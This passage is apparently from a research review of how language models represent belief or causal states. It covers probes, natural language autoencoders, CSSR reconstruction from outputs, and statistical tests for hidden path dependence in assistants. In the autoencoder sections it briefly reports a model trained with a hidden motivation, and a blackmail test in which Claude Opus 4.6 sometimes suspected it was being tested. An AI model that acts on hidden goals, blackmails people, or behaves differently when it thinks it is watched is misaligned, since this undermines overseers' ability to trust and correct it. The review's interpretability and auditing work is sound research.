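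Most of this research studies the residual stream, a list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token in the context. In Llama-3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The list initially represents only its token. Each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers then adds to these numbers, partly through attention, which brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers use linear probes to read concepts or quantities from these lists.

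### What an ideal observer would track

To know what to look for, researchers start with processes simple enough that they can calculate the best possible prediction. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a sequence that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins partway through knows the rule but not the position in the cycle. The observer can at best track a mixed state, or belief state, which here is the probability of each position given the digits so far.

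If the first two digits are 01, they must be the fixed pair, so a random digit comes next and then a 0. If they are 10, either one could be the random digit, and both cases are equally likely. After either 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the sequence began with 01, and has only a 25% chance of being 0 if it began with 10.

Training a model only to predict the next token still favors keeping track of this difference, because it will affect the prediction one digit later. The same is true of any difference between futures, however distant. The argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which pass a single internal state from step to step and can't recover information they drop. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can compute the difference from earlier tokens when a prediction depends on it, so only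 experiments can show whether transformers track belief states anyway.

Shai and colleagues found that the predictive state is visible in the activations of small transformers. They trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The process's belief states, which are the probabilities of each hidden state given the symbols so far, form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Although the transformer never saw the hidden states, a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the triangle reproduced the fractal, even for sequences not used to fit the map. The match improved during training and vanished when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

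Another of their processes produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next bit, but the model's activations still distinguished them. Distances between activations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained this pattern, so the researchers had to combine the activations from all layers to find it. A model can drop a distinction before its final layer if the next token doesn't depend on it, so a tester who reads only one layer may miss part of the state.

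The belief states that keep recurring correspond to the causal states of the process, so the predictive state is visible in the model's activations for these toy processes, which had at most five hidden states and three symbols. For ordinary language, the ideal belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could represent it only in compressed form. Nobody can calculate that ideal state to compare it with the model's activations.

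### Does the model use the belief?

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, such as the withdrawn values that Dokme and Heck could still read from activations. Two studies from late 2026 therefore changed the belief inside a toy model and checked whether its predictions changed to match.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained models with 4,051 parameters on groups of three symbols. Each group represented a two-valued cause and its two effects, in random order. In one type of group, each effect matched its cause 90% of the time. One effect therefore gives odds of 9 to 1 that the cause has the matching value, a second effect that agrees raises the odds to 81 to 1, and one that disagrees returns them to even. For one type of group, they left out of training the step from both effects to the cause, and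 the models still made roughly the right inference. When they altered the models' internal belief about the cause, the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied a setup closer to a conversation. They simulated two agents that responded to each other's outputs and trained a transformer to predict the combined record. The transformer represented its belief about each agent in a separate part of the residual stream, and linear probes recovered these beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992.

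For ten agents with three hidden states each, a joint belief takes 59,048 numbers, while ten separate beliefs, one per agent, take 20 in total. This saving can disappear if the record gives different outputs the same label, as happens in a log that records every reply only as "helped" or "refused".

The researchers then replaced the model's belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the model's original predictions and those an ideal observer would make from the new combination of beliefs. This method didn't work for some other processes. The agents were far simpler than people or assistants, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model represents the user separately from the task.

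### Does a proposed state govern what follows?

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested when it is justified to sort a model's activations into a few groups and call each group a state. X trained 15 small transformers on a process with four hidden states, in three versions that differed only in how clearly the visible symbols revealed the hidden state. X then sorted each model's activations into four groups and compared how often they moved between groups with the true transition probabilities. The table shows the average divergence between the two, where lower is better.

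| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols revealed the state clearly, a network with random weights did about as well as a trained one, because the input already contained the answer and even an untrained network passes some of its input along. Training made a clear difference only in the middle version. Probes for the belief state also worked about as well on untrained networks, and using the last four symbols alone worked as well or better. Shai and colleagues' fractal is stronger evidence of learning because it emerged during training.

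X also swapped activations between sequences. In the clearest version, a swap between groups changed the model's output by 0.227 nats more than a swap within a group (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The difference fell to 0.072 nats in the middle version and 0.002 in the last. The groups therefore affected the model's behavior when the symbols were informative.

Even then, the current group was not a sufficient statistic for the next one. In the clearest version, knowing the current group reduced uncertainty about the next from 1.371 to 1.266 nats, and knowing the previous group as well reduced it to 1.256. A group label probably loses information because it gives the most likely hidden state but not its probability.

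### The same answer now, different answers later

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied general language models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, on structured tasks about relations, programs and proofs. They recorded the activation at the end of a prompt before choosing what to ask next. They then tried many follow-up operations, such as comparing, inverting or updating values, and treated two activations as equivalent if they led to similar response probabilities. This follows the definition of a causal state, but uses a fixed list of tests instead of every possible future.

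Some of the prompts had the same answer now but different answers later. For example, two programs might both set A to 4, but one sets B to 1 and the other sets B to 7. A question about A has the same answer in both programs until an instruction adds B to A, after which the correct answers are 5 and 11. A probe trained on the present answer would treat the two states as identical.

The researchers also tested whether one compact code, computed from the activation, could serve all the later operations. This shared code described the models' responses in fewer nats than a separate code for each operation did (1.292 against 1.508 for Qwen, and 1.187 against 1.481 for Llama). Blocking the internal paths that seemed to carry the code removed about 75% of the measured effect, while blocking similar paths elsewhere removed 15%. The researchers then applied the method to 16 small networks whose internal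 design they knew. It identified 14 correctly, and one of its two errors was finding a shared code in one of the 12 networks that had none.

The shared code is still far from a sufficient state. The researchers rebuilt each activation from its code and compared the responses that the original and rebuilt activations would produce. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged 0.34 for Qwen and 0.33 for Llama. This measure ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to a maximum of 1 in bits or 0.69 in nats, so the code lost a lot of information even for the operations tested.

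### Putting an activation into words

All these methods produce numbers, and researchers must know in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that produces text instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone.

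Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training scores each description by how closely the activation rebuilt from it matches the original. The verbalizer is rewarded for descriptions that give a closer match, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the same descriptions. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be thinking about at the end of various text snippets. A penalty for drifting too far from this starting style helps keep the descriptions readable.

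The score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The warm start typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things that the model doesn't state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. An automated investigator using an NLA identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

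An NLA description is a statement of a model's current state, written by another model and scored by how accurately the first model's activations can be reconstructed from it. But the score measures the size of the reconstruction error, not its effect on behavior. If the coding assistant's inclination to ask before deleting accounts for 0.1% of the variance in its activations, a description could omit that inclination and still score 0.999.

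### One layer at one position

Even a perfect reconstruction of the activation wouldn't be sufficient for predicting all of the model's future behavior. The Claude NLAs read one token's activation about two-thirds of the way through the model. The remaining layers still attend to earlier tokens, so the next token also depends on activations that the description doesn't cover. An activation from the final layer would determine the probabilities of the next token, but not of the one after it, because the model then processes the new token and attends to all the earlier ones again at every layer. In a conversation of 10,000 tokens, a 32-layer model has 320,000 such activations, and an NLA describes one at a time.

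Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied how Claude Opus 4.6 plans a rhyme. At the end of a poem's first line, a text description of the model's activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect. The plan may have been spread over several tokens or stored mainly in another layer, but reconstruction errors could also explain the failure.

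The description of one token can also omit a state that is plain from the nearby text. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of neighboring tokens didn't mention any suspicion.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and a condensed version of the activations from earlier tokens. The extra layers helped it detect some concepts that are clearer in early layers. Adding the earlier tokens clearly improved results on only one test, working out when a book was written. The reconstructor still rebuilt the activations of only one layer at one position, so training did little to reward the verbalizer for describing anything else.

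Bazzani and Mossing also found that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, could explain 64% of the variance in Qwen3-8B's activations. A high reconstruction score may mostly reflect the latest words, so it is weak evidence that a description preserves what matters from an hour earlier.

### Descriptions that need not be true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether the text is true. In their example, a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the link to those words is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about the model's decision can be false without lowering the score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*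 (2026) cites similar evidence from Chalnev, who independently invented a closely related method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which Chalnev took as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

The same paper cites an experiment from summer 2026 in which Zhang and Turner changed only the warm start. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's honest guesses and another on statements Claude deliberately made false. Another Claude model then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text Qwen had read.

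| Warm start | Plausible claims before reward training | Plausible claims after reward training | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False statements | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made hardly any true claims. Reward training also made the honest version less accurate. It did remove useless material. Zhang and Turner had added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, and that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

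The false descriptions may have worked because they still usually quoted the latest token correctly. An NLA trained to write only the final paragraph, which covers that token, scored 0.67. Zhang and Turner used a small, older model and a fifth of the usual number of training documents, so their figures may exaggerate the problem for larger models. They note that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were plausible, even though its reconstruction score was only 0.61.

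A false description can still be sufficient if its reader knows how to decode it. For example, "I'm tired" could predict short answers from an assistant that can't be tired. The reconstructor learns to decode descriptions in training, while a person reads them at face value. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore also scores descriptions with a separate reconstructor that didn't train alongside the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so they saw little sign of a private code in the wording. They advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking any conclusion by other means.

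Anthropic does not appear to have replied directly to Zhang and Turner, but a November 2026 paper by Bazzani and Mossing addresses the same weakness. Mossing also worked on the original method. For a short final phase of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a Claude model reward true claims and penalize false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training only made the descriptions vague. They also found that long training could make descriptions less useful for some purposes, such as revealing how a model had solved a math problem, even as the reconstruction score kept rising.

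Their results show that the descriptions are useful despite these faults. Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself, so its activations contained information that was missing from its direct answers. But none of their improvements helped determine whether the model would have answered a question correctly without a misleading hint.

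Bazzani and Mossing cite a related result by Karvonen and colleagues, who tested how well existing tools could predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior. Several methods based on activations, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript alone. An NLA description would be sufficient only if the transcript added nothing to it, which is a much harder test to pass.

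## Can a model's states be reconstructed from its outputs?

The companies behind the leading assistants don't let outsiders read their models' activations, so most testers have only the outputs. A causal state is defined only in terms of histories and what tends to follow them, so in principle anyone with enough output can work out the states. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield published a method for doing this, called causal-state splitting reconstruction (CSSR), in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* (2002).

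CSSR takes a long record of symbols, such as H for a reply that helps and R for one that refuses, and sorts histories by how they end. The user sets the length of the longest ending to consider and the significance level of a statistical test. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Put every history in a single state. This amounts to assuming that the past makes no difference.
2. Extend the endings one symbol further back. For each longer ending, count how often each symbol came next, and test whether these counts differ significantly from those of the state that holds the shorter ending. If they don't, keep the longer ending in that state. If they do, move it to another state that it matches, or create a new state if there is no match. Repeat until the endings reach the maximum length.
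3. Drop any state that the record can leave but never re-enter. Then check, for each remaining state and symbol, that all the endings in the state lead to the same next state. Split any state that fails, and check again until none does.

Step 2 yields states that predict the next symbol. Step 3 ensures that the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Together, these properties make the states sufficient for predicting the whole future. When step 3 splits a state, each piece keeps the same next-symbol probabilities, so the property from step 2 still holds.

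### The toy assistant again

The toy assistant, whose chance of refusing depends on its last two replies, shows what each step contributes. The table assumes a record long enough to give exact probabilities.

| Stage | States, with the chance of refusing next | Equivalent summary |
|---|---|---|
| Length 0 | all histories (0.30) | none |
| Length 1 | H (0.14), R (0.67) | the declaration, "open" or "cautious" |
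| Length 2 | HH (0.1), HR with RH (0.4), RR (0.8) | the count of refusals in the last two replies |
| After the final splitting | HH (0.1), HR (0.4), RH (0.4), RR (0.8) | the causal states |

At length two, CSSR gives RH its own state because its chance of refusing next, 0.4, is well above the 0.14 for H. HR no longer fits with R and joins RH, which has the same chance of refusing next. Length three changes nothing, because the third-last reply has no influence. In the final step, CSSR checks which state each history leads to after another refusal. HR becomes RR and RH becomes HR. Since RR and HR belong to different states, CSSR separates HR from RH.

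In the full reconstruction, each label the assistant declares covers two of the four causal states. A tester who stopped at length one would conclude that the label describes the assistant's state perfectly. Recording the label takes 0.88 bits on average, compared with 1.57 for the causal state.

Real records give counts instead of exact probabilities. In 200 replies, HR would come up about 20 times and be followed by 8 refusals, while the 60 R's would be followed by 40. A chi-squared test at the 1% level doesn't distinguish these two refusal rates, so CSSR would leave HR and R together. With 2,000 replies in the same proportions, CSSR would find all four states.

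### How much data it needs

Shalizi and colleagues prove that as the record grows, the probability that CSSR puts any history in the wrong state falls to zero, whatever the significance level. The proof assumes that a given history leads to the same probabilities whenever it occurs, that the process has a finite number of causal states, and that each state has at least one history ending, of some limited length, that identifies it. Once the states are right, quadrupling the data halves the prediction error.

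The third assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. In the Even Process, where 1s come in blocks of even length, a long run of 1s doesn't identify the state, but a history ending in 0 identifies one state and a history ending in 01 identifies the other. CSSR can therefore learn this process from short endings.

But the assumption fails for the version of the toy in which users can ask the assistant to apply the standard from its first reply. No stretch of recent replies shows what the first one was. Each conversation also has only one first reply, so the tester would need many separate conversations rather than a longer record of one. Anything else settled at the start of a conversation, such as the system prompt, can cause the same problem.

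The number of endings grows exponentially with their length. With two symbols there are 32 endings of length five, and with 20 symbols there are 3.2 million. Shalizi and Shalizi (2004), in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, give a limit on the usable length:

maximum length ≈ log N / h

N is the number of symbols in the record, and h is the entropy rate, the uncertainty about the next symbol given the whole past. A tester who doesn't know h can safely use the logarithm of the number of distinct symbols in the code instead. Under this rule, 10,000 replies support endings of length 13 if the code has two symbols, but only length 3 if it has 20. If the rule were applied directly to text with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a record of a billion tokens would support endings of length 1.

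The method works well for small processes. Shalizi and Shalizi measured how far the predicted probabilities of ten-symbol sequences were from the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. For the Even Process, the average error was 1.10 with a record of 100 symbols, 0.19 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 10,000. The usual alternative, fitting models with different numbers of hidden states and keeping the one that does best on fresh data, still had an error of 1.15 with 10,000 symbols. But both processes they reported on had only two symbols.

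### When more data makes it worse

CSSR can get worse as a noisy record grows. Henter and Kleijn's corrupted two-state process, described earlier, has infinitely many causal states that barely differ. A longer record lets the statistical test detect smaller differences, so the algorithm keeps adding states.

Henter and Kleijn fixed this by capping the sample size used in the test. Their experiment set the cap at 1,095, so the test treated an ending that occurred a million times as if it had occurred 1,095 times, and ignored differences too small to show up in a sample of that size. They ran this variant, called robust causal states, 200 times at each of several record lengths from 1,000 to 100 million symbols. With a million symbols or more, it found the two original states every time. The original CSSR never did so with records longer than 100,000 symbols. The cap also hides small but real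 differences, including rare behavior that a safety tester may care about most.

An alternative method in Garrone (2025), *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity*, puts two histories in the same state if the absolute differences between their next-symbol probabilities add up to less than a tolerance. If histories in one state then lead to different next states, the method picks the next state by majority rule.

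On the toy assistant, this procedure would stop at three states, one for each count of refusals, because the majority rule treats HR and RH alike, whereas CSSR would split them.

### Turning replies into symbols

Few real replies are simply H or R, so a tester has to use a program, a person or another model to sort them into a small number of behaviors. The choice of coding scheme can hide path dependence or create it.

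The more obvious risk is that the code makes two histories look equivalent when they lead to different behavior. For example, if it has only one symbol for "did the cleanup task", it records the same thing whether the coding assistant asked before deleting the old build files or deleted them immediately.

A code that gives different kinds of reply the same label can create apparent path dependence. Suppose that when an assistant helps, it gives partial help immediately after a refusal and full help otherwise. It refuses next with probability 0.1 after full help, 0.4 after partial help and 0.8 after a refusal, so its last reply determines all its later probabilities. If the code marks both kinds of help as H and a refusal as R, the chance of a refusal is 0.1 after HH but 0.4 after RH, because the R shows that the help after it was partial. The older reply therefore seems to influence the assistant,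 although it only supplies information that the code omits.

Using a coarser code for later replies can hide path dependence but can't create it, because the code can't add information about the history. Both errors are possible if the coarser code is applied to what the observer already knows, such as the statement or the last reply. A tester can therefore avoid creating path dependence by comparing conversations with exactly the same statement and coding only the replies that follow, though they may still miss some.

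Pooling data can also hide memory. Garrone studied a simulation of caregivers and the elderly people they look after. Coarsely coded data from all the pairs together seemed to have no memory, but reconstructing each pair separately revealed some. Similarly, a log that combines many users of an assistant could show little dependence on the past even if some of their conversations depend on it strongly.

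### States from agents' records

Two projects from August 2026 built state machines from the records of language model agents. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) used twelve public datasets covering work such as fixing software and customer service. It labeled each message with one of 6 to 42 activities, depending on the dataset, and gave the machine one state per activity plus a starting state.

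This method can't detect hidden path dependence, because it puts all histories with the same last activity in the same state. On the toy assistant, it would return only the two declared labels, with one state after H and one after R. The machines could replay nearly every step of runs the researchers had set aside, but replay checks only whether one activity ever follows another, not how often, so any sequence of H and R would pass. The states are still useful for monitoring. On the best dataset, predictions based on them ranked a failing run above a successful one 94% of the time.

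Cho and colleagues also ran an older algorithm, Alergia, which does compare futures. It works in the opposite direction from CSSR, starting with a separate state for every distinct beginning and merging those whose continuations are statistically compatible. It found 75 states on telecom customer service tasks and 23 on airline tasks, compared with 43 and 18 when states were defined by the last activity.

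The extra states suggest that the last activity wasn't sufficient, but they don't show that the agent's own past influenced its behavior. An agent's earlier steps reveal which task it is working on, and different tasks call for different next steps. The records also include messages from users and tools, so some states may describe the users or tools instead of the agent.

In *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes categories for an agent's actions and the responses the agent gets, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step. Alergia turns the labeled runs into a state machine. The researchers applied this to an agent that tests computer security, aiming to explain its strategies and pass them on to weaker models. They recorded 20 runs of at most 20 turns on each of 12 computers. That gives at most 400 steps per computer, while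 the toy assistant, with only two symbols, needs more than 200 replies. The records may be too short to show how much older steps matter.

### Choosing the inputs and sampling again

CSSR was designed for systems that produce symbols without receiving any, but Shalizi and Shalizi expected that researchers could adapt it to systems with inputs. For an assistant, an ending would have to include the user's messages, and the test would compare replies to the same next message. With five kinds of message and four kinds of reply, each turn has 20 possibilities, so there are 8,000 histories of three turns. Testing each history with all five next messages means estimating 40,000 sets of probabilities.

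A tester has a major advantage over other users of the theory. Someone testing an assistant can copy a conversation and sample a hundred replies from the same history, so rare histories can get as much data as common ones. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) reconstructs causal states from the waiting times between bursts of radio waves from space, and astronomers can only record the bursts that happen to occur. The tester can also compare whole histories instead of their endings, so a difference in the first of twenty turns is no harder to study than one in the last. But a hundred samples for each of the 40,000 sets would take four million replies, so the tester still has to choose which histories and messages to try.

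An algorithm can make that choice as it runs. Carrasco and colleagues extended L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning ordinary finite automata. Their version queries a language model for its next-symbol probabilities after selected histories, each extended with several continuations. It treats histories as the same state as long as their probabilities fall into the same bands, and tries more continuations when the grouping proves inconsistent. If the model has a finite number of states when its probabilities are banded this way, the algorithm finds them.

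The L* algorithm needs the exact result for any history it chooses and confirmation of whether a proposed machine is correct, neither of which a deployed assistant gives. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) therefore rejects L* and builds a map of the agent's workflow from ordinary conversations. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) adds that nobody can query an agent thousands of times while it is operating live software.

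Simulated tools avoid the second problem, and repeated sampling gives a good estimate of the probabilities. But nobody can confirm that the finished machine is complete. The tester can only check whether it predicts new conversations.

### Same state, same continuations

A tester who already has a candidate state doesn't need to reconstruct one. Vafa and colleagues developed two metrics for systems whose true state is known. Sequence compression checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Sequence distinction checks whether, after two histories that lead to different states, the model allows the continuations that should tell them apart.

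In both tests, the model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The compression test takes a pair of histories and samples 30 continuations after one of them. The pair fails if the model disallows any of these continuations after the other history. The distinction test measures precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall, the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

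| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In a compression failure, a model behaves differently after two histories that lead to the same true position. This is hidden path dependence, except that the histories share a true position rather than a stated state. The Othello model trained on championship games almost never treated two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board. It had scored about as well as a model trained on synthetic games on older tests, which checked only whether next moves were legal and whether a probe could recover the board. The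 compression failure mattered when the researchers replaced a random 10% of the models' moves with other legal ones. The championship model then completed only 5% of its games legally, compared with 97% for the synthetic model.

Small differences can produce a compression score of 0.00. A pair can fail because one move has a probability of 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after the other. Strong players also avoid many legal moves, so a model trained on their games may give a legal move less than 1% even when it tracks the board correctly. An average measure such as conditional mutual information would measure how much these failures matter for prediction.

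The model trained on random walks passed the compression test every time with single-turn continuations, but only half the time with longer ones.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight chat models on puzzles about seating three people. They gave a model two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, then asked whether a further clue was consistent with each set. A model passed this compression test if its answers for the two sets matched. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it passed the compression test for only 21% of states. The other models scored between 8% and 53%. The true rates were probably lower, because the researchers tried only five further clues per pair. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

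Later work, such as Ma and colleagues' experiments on activations, has applied similar ideas to cases where the true state is unknown. For a deployed assistant, its statement of its current state can take the place of the Othello board. Compression then tests sufficiency, meaning whether conversations that end in the same statement continue alike. Distinction tests whether the assistant behaves differently at all after different statements.

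No published study appears to have reconstructed the causal states of a deployed assistant. *Old Habits Die Hard* models refusals and hallucinations in chat models as Markov chains, but the researchers chose the two states in advance. Cho and colleagues' states depend only on the last activity. *ATLAS* comes closest in method because it infers states from differences in later behavior, but it models an agent and the computer it is working on as one system. To separate the two, the tester would have to control what the computer sends back.

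## How can hidden path dependence be tested for?

To test a stated state, a tester needs at least two conversations that reach the same statement by different routes, and enough runs from each to tell a difference in probabilities from chance. Forked replay supplies the runs, but *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that a fork alone doesn't prove what caused a difference. The tester still has to report how they randomized the runs, how often they repeated them and what else might have varied.

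For the coding assistant that ends its message with "I'm ready to continue; nothing is blocked", a test could go like this:

1. Collect histories that end in that sentence. Include some that differ in a way that might matter, such as a complaint about a deleted file in one and a complaint about needless questions in another.
2. Write the follow-up messages and choose the analysis before looking at any results.
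3. Copy each conversation many times just after the statement, together with its files and anything else the tools can read.
4. Send the same follow-up messages to every copy, in random order, at the temperature the deployed assistant uses.
5. Label each continuation, for example by whether the assistant asked before deleting. Whoever does the labeling shouldn't know which history came before.
6. Test whether the labels depend on the history.

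Short statements recur often enough to make the first step practical. If a history leads to a given statement in one attempt out of 20, there is a 95% chance of getting it at least once in 60 attempts. One match is enough, because the tester can copy that conversation. A page-long handoff summary will almost never recur word for word. The tester can insert the same summary into several histories by hand, but if the assistant would never have written it after one of them, a difference in later behavior is weak evidence about real conversations.

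Scripted follow-ups stop making sense once the copies diverge, so a test over many turns needs a simulated user. That user should see only what the assistant has written since the fork. If it could read the earlier conversation, it might send annoyed messages to one set of copies and friendly ones to the other, and the test would pick up the effect of the user's memory.

### Two null hypotheses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. Here *s* is the statement, *h* and *h′* are histories that end in *s*, and *u* is the sequence of follow-up turns.

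Prediction reading: P(continuation | h, u) = P(continuation | h′, u) for every h and h′

Replacement reading: P(continuation | h, u) = P(continuation | s, u) for every h

To test the prediction reading, the tester keeps the full history in every copy and compares the histories with each other. To test the replacement reading, the tester also runs copies that keep only the system prompt and the statement, and compares each history with these separately, because an average could hide opposite changes. If the statement is worded identically in every history, one set of statement-only runs is enough for all the comparisons. With 20 histories, one statement-only condition, five follow-ups and 50 runs of each combination, both tests together take 21 × 5 × 50 = 5,250 runs.

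The statement-only copies also provide a check on the experiment. They have no access to the deleted conversation, so if copies from different histories still behave differently, information about those histories must be reaching them some other way, most likely through the files.

If the current state is a sufficient statistic, a model should perform the same given the state alone as given the state and the history together. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) tests whether models trained on puzzles treat the current board as sufficient. Given only the current board, the models solved 39.2% of Sudoku puzzles, and given only the earlier boards and moves, they solved none. The paper concludes that they rely mainly on the current board, which seems right, but this comparison doesn't show that the board is sufficient. The models were less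 accurate with the board alone than with the board and the history together.

### How many runs?

For a behavior that either happens or doesn't, the tester compares two proportions. A test at the 5% significance level wrongly reports a difference in 5% of cases where none exists. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. With rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p̄, the number of runs needed from each history is about

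n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For the toy assistant's two kinds of "cautious" history, which lead to refusal rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the formula gives 23 runs per history. The table adds some harder cases and lists the information in bits, assuming the two histories are equally common.

| Chance of the behavior after each history | Difference in percentage points | Information in bits | Runs per history |
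|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.80 | 40 | 0.12 | 23 |
| 0.10 and 0.15 | 5 | 0.004 | about 690 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 1 | 0.001 | about 2,300 |
| 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | about 23,500 |

The formula is unreliable for very small samples. For the coding assistant's rates of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives five runs, but Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on the same approximation, requires seven.

Many audits use too few runs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examines audits that ask a model the same question repeatedly and record which brands it recommends. In one dataset with ten runs per condition, the chance of detecting even a large effect was between 43% and 63%. Reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs.

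A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect, so the tester should also report the size of the difference. Percentage points are easier to interpret for a single behavior, while differences in bits can be compared across behaviors and with the shortfall that defines sufficiency. But a serious difference can look trivial in bits, such as the doubling of a rare behavior in the last row of the table.

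Estimates in bits are also biased upward, because random variation between small samples looks like information. With 20 histories, ten runs of each and a yes-or-no behavior, a sufficient statement would appear to omit about 0.07 bits on average, which is as much as the toy assistant's declaration actually omits. The tester can estimate this bias by shuffling the history labels many times, recalculating after each shuffle and averaging the results, then subtract that average from the original estimate.

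### Comparing whole texts

Labels miss whatever the tester didn't think to label. A kernel two-sample test compares whole replies. The kernel is a formula that scores how similar two texts are, and the test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between replies after history A and replies after history B is close to zero if replies after the same history are no more alike than replies after different histories. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled MMD is at least as large as the original.

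Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this to check whether companies that serve Llama models were serving the versions Meta released. A kernel that counts only exact matches is nearly useless for long replies, because two samples are rarely identical. A better kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, it had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as storing the model's weights at lower precision or adding a hidden watermark to its text.

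That kernel suits small changes to a model better than changes in an assistant's decisions, because one extra word at the start of a reply shifts every later token out of position. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) instead convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the embeddings. They sample replies to an original and an edited prompt, then test whether similarities between the two groups differ from similarities within the original group. GPT-4's answers to a health question changed detectably when it was instructed to act as a comedian, but not as a doctor. They also found changes harder to detect in longer inputs, which would make long conversations harder to test.

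A third method is to train a classifier to predict which history a reply followed. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) describes the general version of this method, which is to train a classifier on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest.

If the two histories are equally common and the classifier is right 75% of the time, the replies carry at least 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits about which history preceded them.

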